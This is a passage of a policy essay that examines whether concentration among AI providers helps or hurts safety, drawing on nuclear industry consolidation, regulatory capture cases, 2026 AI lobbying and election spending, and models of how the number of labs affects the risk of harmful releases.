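### Competition or consolidation?

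The sales changed both who owned the reactors and how those owners earned money. Taylor and Wolak report that the twelve largest utilities owned 54 percent of US nuclear capacity in 1999, and that by 2012 ten owned more than 70 percent. The number of companies operating reactors fell from 45 in 1995 to 25. Exelon, which formed in 2000 when PECO merged with another utility, ran ten plants that produced about a fifth of the country's nuclear power.

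Comparing sold and unsold reactors does not by itself separate the effects of these two changes. Large operators could use the same procedures at every plant and apply at one what they learned at another. Taylor and Wolak cite research finding that France, with standard designs and one owner for many plants, reached high operating efficiency much earlier than the United States. The share rule also applies, since Exelon would bear about 20 percent of the industry's loss if an accident turned the public against nuclear power.

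How a commission sets prices can also have a large effect, even without competition or a merger. In 1988 California's commission agreed to pay Pacific Gas and Electric a fixed price for each unit of power from its Diablo Canyon plant, well above the plant's running cost. The company was still a regulated monopoly, but now it lost money whenever the plant stopped. Taylor and Wolak report that other states adopted similar schemes with similar results. Those results show that a regulator can make a monopolist lose money when its plant shuts down, but they concern output and costs, so they don't prove that safety improved.

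The nuclear consolidation did not create a monopoly over electricity either. Coal and gas plants usually set the market price, so even Exelon had to compete with them. The nuclear evidence therefore supports large operators that still face competition and strict safety regulation. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of a merger that would leave customers with only one or two AI providers.

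### How reactor owners policed each other

Safety had been improving for years before the sales, partly because of an organization the industry set up. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel appointed by President Jimmy Carter recommended an industry safety body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), and that December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

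Walter McCarthy, the chief executive of one nuclear utility, told his peers that "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Taylor and Wolak quote him from Joseph Rees's history *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The country had other ways to make electricity, so one more accident could lead the government to close every reactor. Taylor and Wolak think banks lack this incentive to police one another because people consider finance too essential to shut down. AI providers may currently fall between the two, and the threat of banning the whole industry becomes less credible as more businesses depend on AI.

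INPO sends teams to assess each plant's staff, equipment, procedures and management. By 2010 it had done more than 1,200 of these reviews. Rees describes annual meetings at which INPO's president, Zack Pate, showed all the chief executives how their plants ranked, from one to five. Executives whose plants got a one received praise and a plaque. Those whose plants got a four or five sat through a frank discussion of their problems in front of their peers, which one executive called "management by embarrassment".

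The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) originally sent its plant evaluations to the whole industry. Rees found that their wording became very diplomatic because the chief executives who controlled INPO worried that the reports could harm them. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and a later head of the institute said this made discussions more candid. Outside evaluators at AI labs may face a similar choice between informing the public and speaking bluntly, although METR's board, unlike INPO's, isn't made up of executives from the companies it evaluates.

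Embarrassment wasn't always enough to make a utility fix its problems. At Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, INPO found that managers were unwilling to enforce proper standards, and a year later it found serious problems again. A stern letter and a private meeting with the chief executive didn't resolve them. Eventually an industry panel criticized the company's leaders so harshly that the company's board pushed them into early retirement, and their successors made the changes INPO wanted.

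INPO could not close Peach Bottom, but the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could, and in March 1987 it ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. So the company was already losing money because of poor safety by the time the board acted. The risk of an unplanned outage fell after Three Mile Island, and it fell most at the plants that had been worst. But the NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident, so INPO can't be credited with all of the improvement.

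After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar institute for offshore drilling. Its co-chair, Bill Reilly, wanted one "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). In *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its final report, the commission concluded that the industry needed effective government oversight to reduce its risks enough, but that oversight alone would not be enough.

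New companies are now testing INPO's voluntary model. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to the institute, but that by April 2026 only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined its programme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later. A start-up with no working reactor has little to lose from an accident elsewhere, although established companies could lose a great deal from an accident at the start-up. The NRC also plans fewer inspections, and its chair justifies many of its changes by citing the industry's safety culture. That reasoning is risky if that culture depends partly on the NRC.

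### Treating AI providers as utilities

Vipra and Korinek suggested in 2023 that governments regulate leading AI providers somewhat like utilities. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, make a detailed legal case for this. They divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and argue that a few large companies control the technology that applications depend on. They want rules that apply in advance, because antitrust courts deal with one case at a time, often years after the conduct began.

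Some of Narechania and Sitaraman's rules come from utility law. A government could stop companies from owning several layers of the industry, require them to serve all customers on equal terms, regulate their prices or make their systems work with those of rivals. It could also provide a public alternative. Their earlier draft also listed entry restrictions and licensing requirements, but the published article's list omits them.

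These rules would mostly help customers and businesses that build on the models. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that they could also reduce bias and invasions of privacy, which may partly result from a lack of competition. But equal access doesn't protect a stranger from a fraudster who uses a model. A strict duty to serve could increase harm, because an AI provider sometimes prevents it by turning away a suspicious customer or withholding a dangerous capability. An AI utility would need clear permission to refuse service on safety grounds.

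Regulators would also have trouble keeping up, because a model, unlike a kilowatt-hour, may be obsolete before its first rate case ends. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the industry's structure changes much more slowly than the models do, and that waiting gives companies time to entrench their power. Their reply works for rules about who may own a cloud business, but less well for a commission deciding which precautions a new model needs. The *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would require AI developers to report every quarter on how far they have automated their own research, and to report any material change within four business days. That is much faster than a rate case, but it covers only disclosure.

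A commission would also need to know what it was paying for. INPO and the NRC can count fires and emergency shutdowns, but AI has no comparable set of measures, as Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests showed. Costs are just as hard to classify, because research into controlling a model may also make it more capable, whereas an exhaust filter only cleans the exhaust. If a commission let a provider recover the cost of safety work, the provider would have a reason to call as much of its research "safety" as possible.

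The preference for equipment could do more damage in AI than in electricity. An AI provider's rate base would consist largely of data centres. If the allowed return were generous, the provider would profit from building more of them and could use the extra computing to develop more powerful models. A commission could avoid this by excluding computing for capability research from the rate base, but much of that hardware can also serve customers.

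The exclusive territory is the hardest condition to reproduce. A state can stop a second company from running wires down a street, but it can't easily stop people from downloading an open-weight model or using a foreign one. Suppose a provider with 100 customers has to spend $200 on a precaution, which adds $2 to each bill. If 30 customers switch to an open-weight model to avoid the charge, the other 70 pay about $2.86 each, which may drive away more. The customers who leave may include those whose use the precaution was meant to prevent.

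AI has some of the features that made utility regulation work. A few companies with very high fixed costs develop most frontier AI, so a regulator would have few to inspect. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists other measures already in place, including pre-release testing with a federal centre and safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. But the federal commitments on that list are voluntary, while a nuclear reactor needs a licence that the NRC can suspend. The industry also has its own safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, but a proposal in Lawfare notes that it lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

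A government could add the power to stop unsafe operations without giving any company a monopoly. The reactors in Hausman's study sold power in competitive markets, and INPO's members remained separate companies, yet the NRC could shut down any of them. Under ARI's framework, private examiners might eventually help check the labs, but only the government would impose binding penalties.

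## How concentration changes political influence over the rules

Companies that face binding safety rules try to influence them, and concentration can affect how hard they try and how often they succeed. A merger might make a lab more careful about accidents but also help it defeat a law that would have made it pay for them, which could leave outsiders worse off.

### Who pays for the lobbying

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups pursue a shared interest more readily than large ones because each member gets more of the benefit. Suppose a safety rule would cost an industry $100 million, split by market share, and defeating it would cost $15 million. In an industry of ten equal firms, none would lobby alone to save $10 million, but in an industry of four, any firm would do so to save $25 million. The rule is defeated if even one firm has more than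 15 percent of the market, because that firm would save more than it spends on lobbying. This can happen in an industry with a low Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index, such as one where a single firm has 20 percent of the market and eighty firms have 1 percent each, which gives an index of only 480.

The share rule applies to politics because a firm with a larger market share also takes into account more of what a safety rule would cost the industry.

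The ten firms could still defeat the rule through a trade association for 1.5 each, but each would rather let the other nine pay. The public has the same problem on a larger scale. If the rule would spare a million people harm worth 300 in total, its benefit is three times its cost. But each person would gain only 0.0003, so nobody would spend 15 to defend it.

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation because a government can keep rivals out. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. Economists call it regulatory capture when regulation serves the regulated firms at the public's expense.

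Lobbying to weaken a rule affects outsiders differently from lobbying for a rule that keeps rivals out. Suppose a yearly safety audit costs every firm 10. That is 1 percent of revenue for a firm with revenue of 1,000, but half for a firm with revenue of 20. The large firm may support the audit because it drives the small one out. Customers then pay higher prices, but an effective audit still protects outsiders from accidents. Outsiders lose if the audit is expensive and useless, or if it replaces a stronger rule.

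### Gains that competition takes away

Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, give a second reason concentrated industries may lobby more. When firms compete on price, they pass some of what they win from the government on to their customers. In the earlier market, customers buy 10 − P units and each unit costs 2 to make. Suppose a rule that handicaps a rival product makes customers willing to pay 1 more per unit.

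| Market | Industry profit before | Industry profit after | Gain per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 16 | 20.25 | 4.25 |
| Two Cournot firms | 14.2 | 18 | 1.9 |
| Perfect competition | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If getting the rule passed costs 3, the monopolist lobbies for it. The two Cournot firms would together gain about 3.8, but neither would gain enough to pay for it alone. Most of the difference between one firm and two therefore comes from Olson's collective action problem, and a smaller part comes from competition. If AI labs undercut each other's prices almost down to cost, they would gain little from shutting out a smaller rival.

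### A standard that only the leader can meet

Callander, Foarta and Sugaya (2022), in *Market Competition and Political Influence*, model how protection and market power reinforce each other. Two firms compete year after year, and a self-interested policymaker can set a minimum technology standard that only the leading firm can meet. The leader then has the market to itself and passes part of its extra profit to the policymaker.

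This feedback has a limit. Suppose the leader would earn 10 alone and 6 alongside its rival. Protection is then worth 4 to the leader, and the policymaker takes half, or 2. If the leader gets so far ahead that it would earn 12 alone and 11 alongside its rival, protection is worth only 1 and the policymaker gets only 0.5. The policymaker then does better by dropping the standard and letting the rival catch up, so that the leader needs protection again.

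The leader foresees this and stops improving its technology just before that point. In the working-paper version, Foarta, Callander and Sugaya (2021) call the result "the worst of both worlds", because the market has a protected monopolist whose technology has stopped improving. If a rival gives up for good after a period of exclusion, the policymaker loses this leverage and the leader eventually invests more, but the leader still ends up a monopolist.

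In AI, slower progress could at least give safety research time to catch up. But the standard in this model does not protect anyone from harm. The two leading American labs are roughly equal, so neither could easily ask for a standard that it alone could meet, though they could both support one that excluded smaller labs.

### Lobbying after mergers

Cowgill and colleagues tested whether mergers lead to more lobbying, using data from 1999 to 2017 on US companies that publish accounts. They compared each merged company's lobbying spending with the combined spending of the separate companies before the merger, because two companies together spend more than either does alone. The comparison controlled for revenue, industry trends and election cycles. A second method used waves of mergers across the whole economy, which depend less on any one company's reasons for merging.

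After the average merger, lobbying spending rose by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or 15 to 35 percent. As the theory predicts, the increase was larger when the merging companies were in the same industry. Trade associations in consolidating industries also spent more. A merger raised the chance that a company would set up its first in-house lobbying team by 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points, at a time when few companies lobbied. Companies that had set up a team lobbied in 87 percent of later half-years. Campaign contributions rose much less, and not in every version of the analysis.

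Companies didn't lobby noticeably more just before a merger, so the increase probably wasn't an effort to get the deal approved. But a company that plans to expand into a heavily regulated business might both merge and hire lobbyists as part of that plan. Lobbying spending is also an imperfect measure of influence. Equitable Growth, a research organisation, points out that much lobbying goes unreported and that a merged company may gain influence in other ways.

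Comparisons between whole industries give a different answer. *Testing Political Antitrust* (McCarty and Shahshahani, 2023) found no evidence that rising concentration had made it much harder for smaller companies to lobby. It also found no correlation between an industry's concentration and the share of revenue it spends on lobbying, according to Fordham Law News (2023). Both studies could be right, since industries differ in many ways that affect lobbying, such as how much they sell to the government. But if concentration were a major cause of political power, the comparison between industries should have shown some sign of it.

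Political influence can also create market power. Fan and Zhou (2023), in *Market Power and Political Connections*, studied changes in the committee influence of members of Congress. When a company had 10 percent more connections to important committee members, its markup (the margin between price and cost) rose by 0.58 percentage points. Weaker competition for government contracts could explain the increase.

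### FirstEnergy's payments in Ohio

In 2019 Ohio passed House Bill 6, which gave more than $1 billion in subsidies to two nuclear plants owned by a subsidiary of FirstEnergy, an electricity company. FirstEnergy and its subsidiary had paid about $60 million to a political group controlled by Larry Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House, who pushed the bill through. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, FirstEnergy admitted its part in the bribery and agreed to pay $230 million. It also admitted paying $4.3 million to a man about to become the state's chief utility regulator. A jury convicted Householder in 2023.

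The sums fit Olson's argument. The subsidy was worth at least 16 times what the companies paid, while the nuclear charge would have cost a household 85 cents a month. The law also cut Ohio's renewable energy requirement and ended its energy efficiency standards. Outsiders therefore lost some protection from pollution, although keeping the nuclear plants open avoided some carbon emissions. Ohio repealed the nuclear subsidy in 2021, after the arrests.

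FirstEnergy's local networks were regulated monopolies, but the nuclear plants sold their power in a competitive market and were losing to cheap natural gas. The case is therefore poor evidence that monopoly alone leads to bribery, since a company may also seek political protection because competition is ruining it.

### Boeing and aircraft certification

Boeing gained influence over its regulator, without bribery, by having its own employees do much of the regulator's checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees check parts of a design on its behalf because it has too few engineers to check everything. In 1997 Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas, its last American rival in large passenger jets. From 2009 Boeing could choose which of its employees did the FAA's checks. *The New York Times* reported in 2019 that Boeing was certifying 96 percent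 of its own work by 2018.

Two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to faulty sensor readings by pushing their noses down. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Boeing had a commercial reason to play the software down, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training. A House committee that investigated the crashes found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging.

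Concentration probably made the FAA more dependent on Boeing, because no other American company had comparable engineers and a long grounding would hurt the country's aircraft industry. But the FAA delegated work to smaller manufacturers too. Boeing was also hurrying because its European rival Airbus already had a more efficient plane on sale. So an industry with two large firms can have a regulator that depends on one of them while the firms are still racing each other to market.

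### Why a few firms can be easier to regulate

A regulator with 40 inspectors can assign ten to each of four firms, but only one to each of 40 firms. A single firm is even easier to watch, but the regulator then has nothing to compare it with. If one lab says a safeguard is impossible while another already uses it, the regulator learns that the safeguard is possible, which a monopolist could have hidden.

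Rivals can also oppose each other's lobbying. Suppose a safety rule would cost one firm 25 but bring its rival 20 in new business. The first would pay up to 25 to defeat the rule, and the second up to 20 to get it passed. If they merged, the new company would lose only 5 from the rule and would fight it less hard, but no firm in the industry would support it.

A company may even support a good rule because it expects to profit. DuPont was the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-depleting chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. It resisted regulation for more than a decade, then called for an international limit in 1986. Governments agreed on one in Montreal in 1987, and in March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

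James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont expected to earn more from substitutes, which it was well placed to develop. DuPont's defenders say it was responding to the science. The company had promised in the 1970s to stop production if the evidence showed CFCs were dangerous, and its 1988 announcement came days after a scientific panel reported measured ozone losses. CFCs also made up only about 2 percent of its sales, so stopping was fairly cheap. Both motives may have mattered. The ozone layer is recovering regardless, because the rule limited the harmful chemicals themselves, whichever company made the substitutes.

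### Lobbying and election money in AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). In the first half of the year, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Google and Microsoft spent more than either, about $6.5 million and $5 million, but roughly the same as in earlier years. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

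The two labs with the most revenue from AI models are not the biggest lobbyists, and they spend very little on lobbying compared with their sales. Anthropic spent about 0.02 percent of its revenue on lobbying in the first half of the year. A lab with 1 percent of the roughly $200 billion generative AI market could spend the same amount in dollars with less than half a percent of its revenue. If a rule could cost such a lab tens of millions of dollars, lobbying against it may be worthwhile even in a market with a hundred equal firms. Concentration therefore probably has little effect on whether AI providers lobby, though it may affect what they ask for and whether politicians listen.

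Elections attracted far more money, and people connected with the two leading labs backed opposite sides. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It favors light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

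*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), though such a gift can free other donations for campaigning. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) reports a total of more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 congressional races, according to a count cited by Stan.

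The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law who was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered. Gage found that the Democrats Public First backed won and the Republicans it backed mostly lost, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Because of this, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes AI's effect on the congressional results as unclear.

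Money also had less influence where voters could see the harm. They voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, even though each voter had only a small stake. Olson's argument applies better to technical details that few voters follow, such as the definition of a dangerous model.

If OpenAI and Anthropic merged, the combined company would be unlikely to fund both sides of an election, so their rivalry gives politicians some protection from pressure by a united industry. That protection disappears when the labs want the same thing, such as the liability exemption they reportedly sought. No large AI company had an obvious reason to fund a campaign against the exemption.

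### The dispute over mandatory testing

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating AI somewhat as the FAA regulates aircraft. Outside experts would have to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a model's release. Anthropic's accompanying proposal, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations by developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research.

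David Sacks calls Anthropic's strategy regulatory capture. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) describes his charge that Anthropic uses fear of AI to get strict rules that only it can easily meet. Sacks also expects models to wait in long queues for approval while Chinese labs face no such delay. Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that Anthropic can afford complex compliance work and a ten-person start-up can't. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word because big companies created the rules in the first place.

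Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the leading labs and help smaller competitors. A ten-person start-up like the one in Miller's example is very unlikely to reach the thresholds, but they don't protect a mid-sized challenger. If testing cost $50 million a year, it would equal 10 percent of revenue for a company that had just passed $500 million, and about 0.06 percent for Anthropic at its October run rate. Charging companies in proportion to their revenue would remove most of the larger company's advantage.

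Testers might also reasonably hold large developers' open-weight models to a stricter standard before release, because developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. That could be right for safety and still help Anthropic, which keeps its models' parameters private. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models.

Kahn defends safety rules by comparing AI with restaurants. Food safety rules may favour large chains, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off. The comparison supports safety rules, but it is less reassuring that competition would survive them in AI, because opening a restaurant costs far less than building a frontier lab.

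Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had offered to lawmakers and Politico obtained in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one. Labs could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic said the draft reflects the framework it had promoted since June.

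These limits look more like protection from the government, which every large lab would enjoy, than like a barrier to rivals. Anthropic had a recent reason to want that protection, because over the summer the government used export controls to shut down two of the company's most advanced models after a series of hurried phone calls. The public may also benefit from a clear legal standard. LawAI, a legal research group, argued that the episode made federal legislation urgent.

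The thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people resemble those in California's law, so Anthropic didn't invent them. A bipartisan House draft from June uses similar figures and also applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The way evaluators would be paid is harder to defend. Unlike Boeing's certifiers, they wouldn't be the company's own employees, but like credit rating agencies, they could lose a client by being strict.

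Anthropic may already have considerable influence over the rules. In October, Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report by Punchbowl, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements with Anthropic had put a bipartisan Senate bill on hold. If the report is right, one company could delay a bill that senators from both parties had nearly agreed on.

### How to tell capture from sincere support

Profiting from a rule is weak evidence of a company's motives, as DuPont's case shows. The choices a company makes when safety and profit conflict are better evidence.

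| Test | Expected if it wants an advantage | Expected if it wants safety | Anthropic's record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that remove its advantage but keep the protection | Opposes them | Accepts them | Supports exemptions for small developers |
| Private drafts compared with public proposals | Drafts are weaker for the public | Drafts match | The draft requires an "imminent" risk, while the public summary refers to a "significant" one |
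| Support when the company gains less from the rule | Fades | Continues | Backed state disclosure laws in 2025, when it was much smaller |

This evidence is inconclusive. The word "imminent" would make it harder to block a model, but a bill needs more exact wording than a public summary, and courts need a definite standard. Anthropic's early support for disclosure laws counts in its favour, but those laws required few changes from it because it already published much of the information they covered.

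Congress could run the first test more directly by proposing that fees be proportional to revenue and that an independent body assign the evaluators. These changes would keep the safety evaluations but remove most of the advantage that Anthropic's critics fear. A company that wanted the evaluations for safety would have little reason to object, unless it could point to a practical problem such as a shortage of qualified evaluators.

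Once a law is in force, its results will be better evidence of capture than anyone's motives. It would suggest capture if evaluators never delayed a model from a company that paid them while serious accidents continued, or if the number of new labs fell but accidents did not. If accidents became rarer and new labs kept appearing, outsiders would have benefited from the rules, even if Anthropic had also profited from them.

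## How the number of providers changes the chance and size of failure

Safety rules can make each provider less likely to cause an accident, but the total risk also depends on how many providers there are. Suppose all providers are the same size and each has a 2 percent chance of a serious failure each year.

| Market | At least one fails | All fail together | Expected share of users hit |
|---|---|---|---|
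| One provider | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Three independent providers | 5.9% | 0.0008% | 2% |
| Three providers that share a cloud host | 4.0% | 1.0% | 2% |
| Twenty independent providers | 33% | practically never | 2% |

If n providers each fail independently with probability p, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which rises with n. This chance matters when a single failure is enough to do the damage, as when a lab loses control of a dangerous model. The chance that all of them fail is p^n, which falls sharply as n grows. This matters when society can cope as long as some provider still works.

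In the third row, a cloud host that all three providers rent from causes half of each one's risk. Failures then tend to coincide, so a year with at least one failure is a little less likely than it would be with independent providers, but total failure is about 1,250 times as likely.

Mergers between large firms barely reduce the chance of a failure somewhere if many small firms remain. If the two largest of twenty providers merged, the concentration index might rise sharply, but the chance of at least one failure would fall only from 33.2 to 31.9 percent. Even this small drop assumes that the merged company is no more likely to fail than either of its parts. If it keeps both research teams and runs as many risky tests as the two firms did, the chance of a failure stays the same.

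### When one careless provider is enough

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, defined a weakest-link good as one whose supply equals the smallest amount anyone provides, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. He found that people neglect such goods less than ordinary public goods, because nobody can rely on others to make up for their own lack of effort.

However, a larger group is more likely to include someone who would take very little care. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied the idea to computer systems and found that weakest-link systems become less reliable as more people with different costs of effort join. Suppose three providers would choose care levels of 9, 8 and 5 if the others matched them. All three settle at 5, because any care above the minimum is wasted. If a fourth provider that would choose 2 joins, all four settle at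 2. If the providers are identical, adding more makes no difference.

The weakest-link model describes misuse better than accidents. If two of three labs refuse to help fraudsters, the fraudsters can all go to the third. Accident risk, by contrast, falls even when only some labs take more care. If three labs each have a 2 percent risk of an accident and two of them eliminate theirs, the total risk falls from 5.9 to 2 percent. Hirshleifer's reassuring result doesn't hold for misuse, because it assumes that everyone responsible for a link suffers when the chain breaks, and a provider may lose nothing when a stranger loses savings to fraud. Varian found that strict liability doesn't generally produce the right level of care in weakest-link systems, but that a negligence rule can, because it sets the same standard for everyone.

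### When careful providers disagree

Risk can rise with the number of providers even if they all have good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several people who can each take some step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each person estimates the step's value with some error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.

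Suppose releasing a model would do harm of 1, and each lab's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single lab would release the model by mistake 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one lab releases it by mistake is 29 percent with two labs, 50 percent with four, and 82 percent with ten.

A lab can correct for this by asking what the release would be worth if every other lab had judged it harmful. In one version of the model, each of four labs should act only if its estimate of the value is more than one standard deviation above zero. The labs could also vote. Three labs that follow the majority make the mistake 6.8 percent of the time, less than half the rate for one lab deciding alone. Having several independent judgments helps as long as no single lab can act on its own.

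By the same arithmetic, having more labs makes it less likely that a beneficial release is held back. If the release would have a benefit of 1, a single lab would wrongly hold it back 16 percent of the time, but four labs would all hold it back only 0.06 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their case, since mavericks and whistleblowers acting against the majority have brought about much progress. A blog post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, makes this its main argument. But failures may be easier to forget than successes, and past successes are weak evidence about releases that are irreversible and might do extreme harm.

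### Open-weight models

Releasing an open-weight model fits the theory closely, because one provider can make a capability available to everyone and nobody can take it back. A company that finds a danger in its closed model can patch or withdraw the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that a fix for an open-weight model works only if developers using the model choose to install it. Developers can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they train it further on harmless data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. This shows that such models are easy to get, but it doesn't show how much harm they have done.

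The providers' motives fit less well, because a company may release a model for profit rather than because it misjudged the danger. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta earned its money from advertising, so giving Llama away cost it little. The first version of Llama was also well behind the best models, and open release was the only way to make it relevant. A market with many labs has many that are behind and therefore have this reason to release their models openly.

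Each open-weight release also makes the next one easier to justify. In August 2025, OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on practical biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). But open models from the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so keeping gpt-oss-120b closed would have done little to hinder an attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the extra danger from one more release its marginal risk and warns that small increases can add up to a large one.

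DeepSeek's new release policy uses a similar comparison. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek can release a model with the fewest conditions if it is weaker in a given area of risk than the strongest existing open-weight model. A model that matches or beats the strongest one needs extra analysis, safeguards and approval. If a model reaches the level of the best closed models, DeepSeek must document a sufficient safety margin before publishing it.

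Suppose the strongest open model scores 60 on a hacking test and DeepSeek has one that scores 65. DeepSeek's model needs the extra approval unless another lab first publishes one that scores 70. With more labs, this reference point is likely to rise faster, even if each lab follows its policy exactly. DeepSeek also sets red lines that don't depend on rivals, and it tests its open models without the safeguards that protect its online service.

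The number of companies can overstate the number of independent decisions. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, the Chinese government could stop most of them at once with a single decision. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance openness against control. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for more open source but also for security and controllability.

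### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, and promised to move their own systems to newer standards by the first half of 2027.

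*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly mixed warnings that confused even security experts and were followed by a plunge in cryptocurrency prices. By the end of the week, two companies and the government could issue coordinated statements. The small number of labs probably helped them coordinate. If twenty labs had found the weaknesses, any one of them might have published first.

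But the restrictions can only gain time. A day earlier, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had written in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a few labs. She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because potential adversaries may make the same discoveries. The labs' statement cites her in support and adds that American labs are not the only ones. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but two labs found weaknesses separately, which is good evidence for her view.

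A weakness might stay secret longer when fewer labs know of it. If each lab that knows has a 10 percent chance per quarter of letting it leak, the average wait for the first leak is about 16 months with two labs and under five months with ten. Sixteen months would be long enough for the labs themselves to move to new standards, though many other organisations may take longer. An outside lab can also end the wait at any time by finding the weakness itself.

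The episode is also an example of shared dependence. Much of the internet's security relies on a few mathematical problems being hard to solve, so a weakness in one can expose banks, hospitals and governments at the same time. The new standards help because they use different mathematics.

### When everyone depends on the same model

Security experts call this kind of dependence a monoculture, by analogy with a field planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. Vipra and Korinek feared the spread of errors from one flawed model, but a monoculture can also do harm when nothing breaks down.

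Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20 percent of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent. Then 0.8 percent of good applicants are rejected by all three. If the employers all switch to the same AI system, which wrongly rejects only 10 percent, each makes half as many mistakes. But the system rejects the same people at every employer, so 10 percent of good applicants are now rejected by all three.

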